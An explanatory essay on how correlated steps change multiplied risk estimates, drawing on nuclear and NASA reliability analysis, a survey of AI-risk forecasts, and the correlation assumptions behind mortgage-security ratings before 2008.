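An increase of 2% per pair can have a large effect on the total because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of steps. Six steps have 15 pairs, so adding 2% for each raises the total by 30%, and compounding raises it by 35%. The table shows the compounded increase for a correlation of 0.5.

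| Steps | Pairs | Standard deviation a tenth of the mean | A fifth | Two fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | × 1.005 | × 1.02 | × 1.08 |
| 4 | 6 | × 1.03 | × 1.13 | × 1.6 |
| 6 | 15 | × 1.08 | × 1.35 | × 3.2 |
| 10 | 45 | × 1.25 | × 2.4 | × 32 |

Compounding is exact if the probabilities have a joint lognormal distribution. It overstates the increase when step probabilities are near 1, because an estimate of 0.8, for example, can be too low by at most 0.2. The last column is therefore only a rough guide.

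A forecaster who gives narrow ranges can therefore ignore this kind of dependence in a short chain. But with six steps, it triples the total when each probability has a standard deviation of two fifths of its mean. Ranges that wide aren't unusual. One example is a probability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85.

### State-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers call dependence between estimates "state-of-knowledge correlation", and it can be much larger in their work than in the table because their estimates are so uncertain. *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) cites a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan for the idea. Reactor parts seldom fail, so one valve's record is too short to estimate its reliability. Engineers pool the records of similar valves and use a single failure rate for all of them.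 If that rate is too low for one valve, it is too low for every valve, even if the valves fail independently.

All the valves then share one uncertain probability X. The correct average for n valves all failing is E[Xⁿ], and the simple product of the averages is E[X]ⁿ. Failure rates often have a lognormal distribution. If the logarithm of X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[Xⁿ] = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2)

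E[X]ⁿ = exp(nμ + nσ²/2)

Dividing the first by the second gives the increase:

exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2)

The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, appears again, now in the exponent. Engineers usually describe the uncertainty with an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median and equals exp(1.645σ). If the error factor is 10, σ is 1.40, so the average probability that two valves both fail is exp(1.96), or 7.1, times the simple product. The covariance formula gives the same factor, 1 + 2.47², because the correlation is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.47 times the mean.

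Song and Kim compare the lognormal with the gamma distribution, another common choice for failure rates. They match the mean and variance of the two distributions and prove that the lognormal never gives the smaller increase. Their formulas give these values:

| Components | Error factor 5, lognormal | Error factor 5, gamma | Error factor 10, lognormal | Error factor 10, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
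| 2 | × 2.6 | × 2.6 | × 7.1 | × 7.1 |
| 3 | × 18 | × 11 | × 357 | × 94 |

For two components, the distributions agree because only the mean and variance matter. For three, the lognormal's longer upper tail makes the increase nearly four times as large when the error factor is 10. With so few failures on record, the data may not show which distribution is better, so an analyst should calculate both.

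Song and Kim consider the practical case of a leak of reactor coolant into low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. Several valves in series normally prevent this, and the leak happens only if all of them fail. The calculation therefore depends mostly on the probability that they fail together, and treating the estimates as independent makes the plant look safer than it is. Separate records for each plant would reduce the problem because fewer components would share an estimate.

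The 2017 guidance on uncertainty from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells plant operators to include the effect of state-of-knowledge correlation or justify treating it as negligible. For accident sequences with several human errors, the guidance also suggests a minimum joint probability of 1 in 100,000. An analyst who wants to dismiss a sequence on the basis of a lower figure has to examine the dependence between the errors in detail. The minimum allows for causes missing from the model, such as an operator falling ill during the accident.

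A simulation usually agrees with the simple product when analysts leave out state-of-knowledge correlation (Deng, 2018), so comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

NASA uses the same correction for spacecraft. Its engineers put similar components in a "correlation class", so each simulation run uses one random value for all of them. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) gives an example with two components whose shared failure probability has a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. The average probability that both fail is 0.026, not the 0.01 you get by squaring the mean, and 20,000 simulated runs gave the same figure.

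They also warn against using lognormal distributions for large probabilities. A lognormal with a mean of 0.5 and an error factor of 5 goes above 1 about 12% of the time. (Collier and Reistle say 24%, which would be right if 0.5 were the median.) Software typically discards those draws, which lowers the mean to 0.33. The steps in AI risk chains often have probabilities this large, so the nuclear formula shouldn't be copied directly. A beta distribution or a distribution over the odds would keep every draw between 0 and 1.

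### Why sums behave differently

When a forecast adds quantities instead of multiplying them, correlation leaves the average unchanged. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Correlation changes the spread, because the variance of a sum includes a term for each pair:

Var(X + Y) = s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁ s₂

A timeline forecast like the one behind *AI 2027* adds up delays. Suppose there are six, each lognormally distributed with a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation of 4 months. The medians in the table are approximate.

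| Correlation between delays | Mean total | Standard deviation | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 36 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 36 months | 24 months | 30 months |

Correlation lowers the median because correlated delays keep the long upper tail, while independent delays partly cancel out, which makes their sum more symmetrical. Forecasters usually report a median date, so correlation can move that date a few months earlier while also making very long delays more likely. The same correlations can change a product much more.

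### Froolow's survey

Most of the numbers so far come from examples in which the dependence is known. The best available test with real AI estimates comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which the health economist Froolow entered in a Future Fund essay contest. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The six questions followed Carlsmith's premises, with two main changes. Respondents assumed that advanced AI had already been invented, and they also judged whether people would avoid deliberately giving it a catastrophic task.

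Each question was conditional on the earlier steps. Multiplying the group's average answers gave 18.7%. When respondents estimated the total directly, the figure was 23.2%, about a quarter higher. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%, so the direct estimate was about a third higher. Respondents may have left some dependence out of their step answers, but the gap could also arise because people tend to overestimate joint probabilities or because of how Froolow averaged the answers.

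The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. To get it, Froolow borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. The computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, multiplied the six answers, and did this 5,000 times. Picking the answers separately treats the estimates as independent.

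When a reader asked what would happen if each person's six answers stayed together, Froolow calculated that as well.

| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each person's answers kept together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% | 1.8 |
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, which is the right average for someone who trusts the 42 respondents equally and wants a single probability. Finding the mixed mean doesn't require a simulation. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the six averages gives 9.7%.

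The geometric means shouldn't differ this much if dependence is the only reason for the gap. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on which answers go together. Mixing the answers therefore doesn't change the geometric mean of the probabilities, as long as every question keeps the same set of answers.

Froolow's explanation is that some answers were missing, which is probably part of the reason. If the spreadsheet skipped a missing answer when multiplying, for instance, it in effect counted that step as certain. But Froolow's figures are geometric means of odds, and dependence can change those too, as when one respondent answers 0.1 to all six questions and another answers 0.99 to all six.

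| | Mixed | Kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.6% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.10% | 0.40% |

The pessimist's total of 94% corresponds to odds of about 16 to 1, a far larger number than the probability, and such high totals are rarer when the answers are mixed. So the gap between 1.6% and 2.3% could come from missing answers, from the use of odds or from both. If it comes entirely from missing answers, and they raised the arithmetic mean in the same proportion, dependence accounts for a factor of only about 1.25. If missing answers made no difference, dependence accounts for the full factor of 1.8. Both ends of this wide range are far below the factor of 18 in the two-person example.

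The choice of average matters more here than the dependence does. With the answers kept together, switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raises the estimate from 2.3% to 17.3%. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

### Froolow's defence of the method

Froolow calls correlated answers the essay's biggest weakness, but argues that the main conclusion still holds because an error of about 50% is modest when people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Froolow also checked for correlations between the survey questions and found more than chance would produce, though most involved the question about alignment.

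Another check merged some of the steps to keep each respondent's answers to them together. Very low totals became less common, but the geometric mean barely changed. This is limited evidence that the dependence is weak, because when totals are low, the geometric mean would barely change even if the dependence were strong.

Froolow's better argument is about the whole distribution. About half of the mixed totals were below 3%, and a few were above 50%, a spread that an average of 10% or 17% doesn't show. If the danger is either very small or very large, society needs a different plan for each case, and it is worth spending money to find out which case we are in. Accounting for dependence doesn't undermine this argument and may strengthen it, because keeping answers together tends to push totals towards the extremes.

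The share of low totals is less secure. In the two-person example, 89% of totals are below 3% when the two people's answers are mixed, but only half are when each person's answers stay together. Mixing makes low totals common because a single low answer is enough to make the total low, and six separate picks are likely to include at least one. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depends on the independence assumption. To support it, Froolow would need to recalculate the share from complete sets of answers.

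### Why disagreement is weak evidence about the events

Another calculation took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his six premises, converted them to log odds, and found the correlation for each of the 15 pairs of premises. Thirteen of the correlations were positive. If each were independently as likely to be negative as positive, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

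The author then tells readers to give this result almost no weight. The 15 correlations come from the same few reviewers, so they aren't independent and the 0.4% isn't a valid significance level. The probability of seeing this pattern under independence is also different from the probability that independence is true. Finally, the author admits wondering whether the matrix would have appeared if it had shown the opposite pattern.

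The author also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to convert another's three premises into six. That reviewer had given 0.95 to a premise that covered Carlsmith's last three, so the author assigned each of them the cube root of 0.95, or 0.983. Splitting a high probability evenly gives one reviewer high values on several premises at once, which adds to the positive correlations that the matrix was meant to measure.

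Even a large and complete survey would mostly measure dependence between estimates, because temperament can affect all of a respondent's answers. It could also miss dependence between events. If everyone in the running example answered 0.5 to all four questions, the survey would contain no disagreement and therefore no correlation. The total would be 0.0625 whether we mixed the answers or kept each respondent's together, but the true total would still be 0.2056.

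Froolow's comparison is still useful for combining the opinions of people who disagree, but we can't use it to estimate, for example, how much more likely hard alignment would make a loss of control.

### A sensitivity check and how to report it

Since the data rarely settle how strong the dependence is, a forecaster should show what happens under several assumptions:

1. Say whether the step probabilities are marginal or conditional. If they are conditional, judge them again with the tests described earlier instead of adding a correlation.
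2. Calculate the product and the Fréchet bounds, and check whether the bounds already settle the decision.
3. List the shared causes and choose weak, middling and strong versions of the dependence that somebody could defend. Include a negative version if there is a story for one.
4. Calculate the total for each version. If the steps are unlikely, try a second copula family or a different distribution for the shared factor.
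5. Move all the step probabilities up together, and then down together, by as much as they would change if the forecaster's general outlook were wrong. This covers the dependence between estimates.
6. Change the most disputed step on its own and compare the effect with that of the dependence.
7. Find the strength of dependence at which the decision would change.

For four steps with marginal probabilities of 0.5, the results could look like this:

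| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| Only the marginal probabilities are known | 0–0.50 |
| Independent steps | 0.06 |
| Weak dependence (ρ = 0.25) | 0.13 |
| Middling dependence (ρ = 0.5) | 0.20 |
| Strong dependence (ρ = 0.75) | 0.29 |
| Independent steps, all raised from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Middling dependence, one step raised from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.23 |

Weak dependence has about the same effect as raising all four steps from 0.5 to 0.6. Changing a single step matters less, especially when the steps are dependent. Raising one step to 0.7 increases the total by 40% if the steps are independent but by only 16% if ρ is 0.5, because dependent steps already tend to happen together. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the total is above 10%, the decision changes at a ρ of about 0.15. The forecaster then only has to defend the claim that ρ is higher than that, which is much easier than defending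 an exact value.

It helps to keep uncertainty about the dependence separate from uncertainty about the step probabilities. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) does this when calculating the chance that a pressure tank fails. It describes the components' failure probabilities in two ways, with intervals alone and with both intervals and probability boxes. For each description, it calculates the result under independence, a mixture of known and unknown dependence, and unknown dependence. Readers can compare the three cases to see what the dependence changes, and the two descriptions to see what better data on the components would change.

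A forecaster with room for only one sentence can still include the main assumptions: "I estimate about 20%, assuming moderate dependence between the steps; it would be 6% if they were independent and 29% if they were strongly linked."

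## The correlation assumptions behind mortgage-security ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had to judge how likely American mortgage borrowers were to default together. They had little evidence, but their judgement determined how many bonds could carry the top rating, AAA.

A bank that lends to home buyers can sell the loans to an investment bank, which pools thousands of them and sells bonds that pass on the borrowers' payments. These mortgage-backed securities come in ranked classes called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the mezzanine tranche loses money only once the junior one is worthless, and the senior tranche loses money only once both are worthless.

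A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a similar set of tranches on a pool of bonds or other debts. In the years before the crisis, CDO managers bought large amounts of the lower-rated tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which were hard to sell to anyone else. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the agencies believed that if one of these securities went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. They therefore gave AAA ratings to most of a CDO, even when its pool consisted mainly of securities rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating.

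### A senior claim on two bonds

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates the method with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. An issuer pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. The senior claim's probability of failure is therefore the probability that both steps of a two-step chain occur.

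If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time and the junior claim 19%. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time and pooling has made nothing safer. For a correlation r between the two defaults,

P(senior claim fails) = 0.01 + 0.09r

P(junior claim fails) = 0.19 − 0.09r

The two probabilities always add up to 0.20. Correlation therefore leaves the average loss on the pool unchanged but moves losses from the junior claim to the senior one.

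An issuer can go further by pooling the junior claims from two separate pairs of bonds and selling a new senior claim on that pool. The new claim fails only if both junior claims fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. A claim on the riskiest pieces therefore looks much safer than the original bonds. This figure assumes that the bonds in each pair are independent and that the pairs are independent of each other.

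Suppose instead that one year in ten is bad, and that each bond defaults with probability 0.55 in a bad year and 0.05 in any other. Each bond still has a 10% chance of defaulting, and r is 0.25 for bonds that share the same bad years.

| How the four bonds default | Senior claim on one pair fails | Junior claim on one pair fails | Senior claim on the two junior claims fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 19% | 3.6% |
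| Each pair has its own bad years | 3.3% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| All four share the same bad years | 3.3% | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation within each pair makes the repackaged claim slightly safer because the junior claims fail less often, but correlation between the pairs makes it much riskier. An analyst could therefore estimate the dependence inside every pool correctly and still rate the repackaged claim far too highly.

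### Li's model of default times

David X. Li worked at the RiskMetrics Group, a firm that sold risk-management software. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed joining the dates on which companies might default, instead of asking whether they default within a fixed period. His method has four stages:

1. Use the market prices of a company's debt to estimate its chance of defaulting in each future year.
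2. Turn those chances into a distribution for the time until it defaults.
3. Join the distributions for all the companies with a copula. Li uses the Gaussian one in his main examples.
4. Draw correlated default times, work out what the contract would pay in each draw, and average the results.

A single copula for the dates of default covers every deadline, as it does for the dates of technical milestones. A correlation between defaults within a year doesn't determine the correlation over ten years. In one of Li's examples, the copula's correlation stays at 0.1, but the correlation between the two defaults rises from 0.021 over six months to 0.038 over a year.

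Another example is a contract that pays $1 when the first of five companies defaults, if that happens within two years. With a constant default rate of 0.1 a year for each company, the contract is worth about $0.58 if the companies are independent and $0.16 if they all default together. Dependence lowers the value here because any one default is enough to trigger the payment.

Li's paper is about companies and doesn't contain a mortgage example. Li shows that CreditMetrics, an existing credit-risk model, already used a Gaussian copula without calling it one, and he takes his correlations from that model rather than estimating them. They describe how the values of companies' assets move together, so anyone applying his method to mortgages would have to find the correlations somewhere else.

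### What the rating agencies used

Coval and colleagues report that Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all offered CDO rating software built on versions of the copula model. But the agencies took their default probabilities from different sources than Li did. Fitch estimated them from the past default records of bonds with each rating. Moody's used the rating its own analysts had already given each mortgage-backed security, without examining the underlying mortgages. Li had argued against relying on default records grouped by rating because agencies reacted more slowly than markets and their broad rating classes often left out facts about individual firms.

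Moody's also had methods that didn't use a copula. Its guidance for CDOs with several kinds of collateral used assumed correlations to calculate a "diversity score", which treats a pool of related assets as a smaller number of independent ones. For n identical assets with correlation r between each pair, matching the variance of the losses gives a score of n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The same formula gives the number of independent votes that a group of AI judges is worth. A hundred bonds would count as about 17 independent bonds if r is 0.05, and about 5 if r is 0.20.

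Independent assets rarely all fail together, even when there are only a few of them, so this shortcut can understate extreme losses. In a later paper, Moody's said its newer correlated binomial method could produce loss distributions with much fatter tails. The change was partly a response to CDOs that held mostly mortgage securities. Mortgage securities made up as much as 75% or even 85% of the collateral in some deals, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's revises CDO correlation*.

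Earlier CDOs were more varied. Some held mobile-home loans, aircraft leases and mutual-fund fees, and several of these did badly. According to the FCIC, many in the industry concluded that variety was a problem because no manager could be an expert in everything. They turned to mortgage securities, which seemed familiar and stable. This made CDO pools depend much more on a single market.

### Where the correlations came from

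With few past defaults to study, Moody's at first relied on its analysts' judgement. Gary Witt, a former managing director there, told the FCIC that Moody's had no good model for the correlation between mortgage-backed securities, so it asked analysts how related they thought the securities were and "made up" the numbers.

Moody's revised its approach in June 2005. It based the new correlations on at least 1,000 rating changes in each major sector, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's implementing changes to its asset correlation framework*. The FCIC found that the data came from a period when house prices were rising, few borrowers were behind on their payments, and unconventional mortgages were rare. Rating changes from such a period contain almost no information about what happens when house prices fall nationwide. Rating changes also depend on the agency's own decisions,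 so if its analysts overlook a shared risk, the data will show little correlation.

Moody's then adjusted the numbers by hand. It raised the correlation if two securities came from the same region, and raised it again if the same company collected the mortgage payments. Other technical choices lowered it. As a result, Moody's considered two mortgage-backed securities less closely related than two securities backed by credit-card debt or car loans.

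The other agencies followed a broadly similar approach but assumed different correlations. Asset Securitization Report's *Research offers new option in debate over CDO correlation* explains that these differences led the three agencies to set different attachment points for synthetic CDOs, which use contracts to copy the risks of a pool of debts. An attachment point is the level of loss on the pool at which a tranche starts to lose money. A month before Moody's announced its new framework, Fitch had warned against relying only on past defaults or ratings.

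After the crisis began, Moody's replaced its assumptions with correlations two to three times as high. To illustrate the effect, suppose that each bond in a very large pool has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and that investors recover half of what a defaulted bond owes. A senior tranche that starts to lose money after losses of 12% is safe unless more than 24% of the bonds default. With a one-factor Gaussian copula, the probability of that is 0.10% if ρ is 0.1, 1.2% if ρ is 0.2 and 2.7% if ρ is 0.3. On Fitch's scale, 0.10% is close to the AAA default rate, while 1.2% would earn about an A and 2.7% about a BBB.

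### How sensitive the ratings were

Coval and colleagues tested this more fully by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds, again with a 5% default probability over five years and 50% recovery. They divided each pool into a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine tranche that absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool in the same way, creating a CDO-squared, which is a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs.

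The researchers, not a rating agency, chose the baseline correlation of 0.20 within each pool. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses that agencies add to ratings.

| Change from the baseline | CDO, mezzanine | CDO, senior | CDO-squared, mezzanine | CDO-squared, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation raised to 0.40 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation raised to 0.60 | B | BBB | C | AAA |
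| Default probability raised to 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability raised to 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |

The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared is the most fragile. Raising the correlation to 0.60 cuts its expected payoff by 25%, and doubling the default probability cuts it by half. In both cases, the security's rating changes much more than the underlying bonds do.

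The simulation makes the senior tranche of the CDO-squared look safer than it probably was, because it sets the correlation between different pools to zero throughout. Mortgage pools from different states share the same interest rates, lending standards and national economy. The two-pair example shows that a repackaged claim depends more on the zero-correlation assumption than on any other.

Coval and colleagues describe 0.20 as the correlation between the defaults of two bonds, but their results don't fit that description. In their baseline, the junior tranche loses money 97.52% of the time and the mezzanine tranche 2.07%. A one-factor Gaussian copula closely reproduces both figures if 0.20 is the correlation between each bond's hidden score and the shared factor. The correlation between two bonds' scores is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If it were 0.20, the mezzanine tranche would lose money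 about 9% of the time and the senior tranche about 1%, which is far too often for an AAA rating.

On this reading, the table's 0.40 and 0.60 correspond to ρ values of 0.16 and 0.36. The ratings would then have been even more fragile than they appear from the labels, since a ρ of 0.16 would be enough to lower the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO from AAA to A.

Ratings also leave little room for error. Fitch's ten investment grades covered ten-year default rates from 0.19% for AAA bonds to 7.26% for the lowest grade. The agencies had built their expertise on single-company bonds, for which misjudging a correlation doesn't matter because the rating doesn't depend on whether other companies default.

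### The downgrades

In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debts, including 14% of those that had started at AAA. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that year, and 27 of them fell to "junk", below investment grade.

Market prices fell too. One index tracked 20 BBB-rated securities issued in the first half of 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). It fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008, when the average rating of its securities was CCC. A downgrade isn't a default, and prices in a panic can fall below what an asset will eventually pay. But a price of 5 cents implies that buyers expected to lose nearly everything, and CDOs full of similar securities had almost no chance of paying out as promised.

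### Wrong correlations or wrong default probabilities

Leaving out the possibility of a fall in national house prices can make both the agencies' default probabilities and their correlations wrong. Suppose a mortgage-backed security has a 1% chance of defaulting if national house prices rise and a 40% chance if they fall, and that the probability of a fall is 10%. An analyst whose data all come from years of rising prices will estimate a default probability of 1% and find no correlation between defaults. The correct default probability is 4.9%, and the correct correlation is 0.29.

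| What the analyst gets right | Default probability | Correlation between defaults | Probability that two securities both default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Default probability only | 0.049 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Correlation only | 0.010 | 0.29 | 0.0030 |
| Both | 0.049 | 0.29 | 0.0161 |

Correcting either number alone still leaves the joint probability more than five times too low. The analyst has to consider a fall in house prices, which changes both numbers at once.

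There is good evidence that at least one agency hadn't seriously considered a sustained fall in house prices. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what drove its ratings of subprime securities. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and the assumption that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. It said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. It also said that with a 2% decline, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

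Moody's defended its work by pointing out that it had become more cautious. According to *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, between 2003 and 2006 it steadily raised the losses it expected on subprime pools and the protection it required for each rating. That may have made the senior tranches of mortgage pools safer, but it would have done much less for a CDO made from the lower tranches of many pools, where the danger was that all the pools would take losses at the same time.

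### Whether a better copula would have helped

The best-known technical criticism of these models is that the Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence, which matters because an AAA tranche fails only when losses are extreme.

In the house-price example, however, the copula's shape matters less than its inputs. Suppose a very large pool of these securities has a senior tranche that loses money when more than 24% of them default. The true probability of a loss is 10%, because 40% of the securities default whenever prices fall. A Gaussian copula gives a probability of about 6% when it uses the correct default probability and a ρ of 0.63, which matches the correct correlation. With inputs from the calm years, the result is practically zero. Good inputs would therefore have made the danger clear, although a Gaussian copula would still have understated it.

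An analyst who had to set the correlation from ordinary years and apply it to a crisis would have been safer using a copula with heavier tails. But the analyst would then have had to estimate the strength of its tail dependence, and the same calm years would have provided little evidence about it. The analyst would also have had to abandon the 1% default probability.

### Incentives and judgement outside the models

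Agencies might have produced good ratings even with crude models if they had wanted to be careful, but they had reasons not to be. The banks that issued the securities chose which agencies to hire and paid their fees, and structured finance brought in 44% of the revenue of Moody's parent company in 2006. Assuming lower correlations allowed a larger AAA tranche, which was easier for the banks to sell. Underwriters adjusted the deals with the agencies' models in mind.

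Even unbiased agencies can produce biased ratings in such a market. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors and the bank hires whichever one estimates the least risk, the chosen estimate will be 0.85 standard deviations too low on average. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with only one agency's rating were more likely to be downgraded later, which fits this explanation. But over 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping for the best rating can't account for most of the failure. The study puts more weight on statistical models that left out how a weak economy raises defaults everywhere.

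Staff could also issue a rating they knew the model didn't justify. In an email that US regulators later published, an analyst complained that her agency's model missed "half" of a deal's risk, and said the agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. Griffin and Tang argue that it is crucial for risk management to know what kind of mistake was made. That seems right, because a better correlation estimate can't help if its users can ignore it.

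Moody's was also short of people and research time. Witt developed a rating method that included correlation directly, but Moody's didn't apply it to CDOs for another year. He also planned to check whether the assumptions for AAA CDOs were consistent with those for the mortgage securities inside them. His managers approved the project, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

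Some of the firms that understood these securities best lost the most, so bad incentives don't explain everything. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches of their own CDOs, and the insurer AIG sold protection on such tranches. The FCIC concludes that these firms believed their models. The banks had other reasons to hold AAA securities, such as lower capital requirements, but a bank that expected these tranches to collapse would have had little reason to keep so many.

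### The dispute over one formula

In his *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called Li's work the formula that killed Wall Street and made it famous outside finance. In his account, the formula became so entrenched, and made people so much money, that they largely ignored warnings about its limits until markets behaved in ways they hadn't expected.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, dispute the idea that one formula caused the crisis. They used documents and 114 interviews with market participants to study a family of Gaussian copula models and how investment bankers worked with them. Many practitioners knew the models' limits and used them anyway. This can be reasonable, because traders at different firms need a common way to quote and compare prices, and a flawed model that everybody knows can serve that purpose better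 than a superior one that nobody else uses.

In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, O'Neil (2012) values the MacKenzie and Spears paper for drawing attention to the politics and pressures of working as a quant (a mathematical analyst at a bank). If analysts already had doubts, teaching them more about copulas would have changed little, because someone with the power to stop a profitable deal had to act on those doubts.

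The limits were public. Embrechts and colleagues published their warning about correlations in 1999, and a year later Li wrote that there is no unique way to join separate default distributions. Salmon is right that people neglected such warnings, but the title of his article gives Li's formula too much of the blame. Li didn't supply the agencies' mortgage correlations or assume that house prices would keep rising. The agencies could have misjudged both the correlations and house prices with the diversity score, or without any copula.

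The copula still contributed, because it let an agency turn a guess about correlation into a precise-looking default probability, which made it easier to sell a pool of BBB securities as mostly AAA. The evidence best supports the explanation that the estimates were wrong mainly because they left out a fall in house prices, that repackaging magnified the error, and that incentives discouraged people from looking for it.

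### What carries over to a staged estimate

Anyone estimating dependence from past data should look for conditions that held throughout the data. For mortgages, this was rising house prices. For AI safety measures, it might be that developers could shut down every system they tested the measures on. Tests under that condition could show that failures are rare and nearly unrelated, even if losing the ability to shut systems down would make several measures fail at once. More tests of the same kind would narrow the error bars without revealing the problem. The estimator has to add the condition as a factor and judge how likely it is to change.

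A single correlation may also not show where the dependence lies. In the two-pair example, the bonds within each pair have a correlation of 0.25 whether or not the pairs share their bad years, but the repackaged claim fails 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.2% in the other. A staged estimate can have the same problem if its author groups related steps, carefully estimates a probability for each group, and then multiplies those probabilities as if the groups were independent.

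Coval and colleagues suggest accounting for uncertainty in the inputs instead of choosing one value for each. For the large pool with a senior tranche that starts to lose money at 12%, an analyst might consider correlations (ρ) of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 equally likely. The tranche's average probability of a loss is then 1.3%, about 13 times the probability at a ρ of 0.1. The analyst can therefore see that the tranche shouldn't be rated AAA without knowing which correlation is right.
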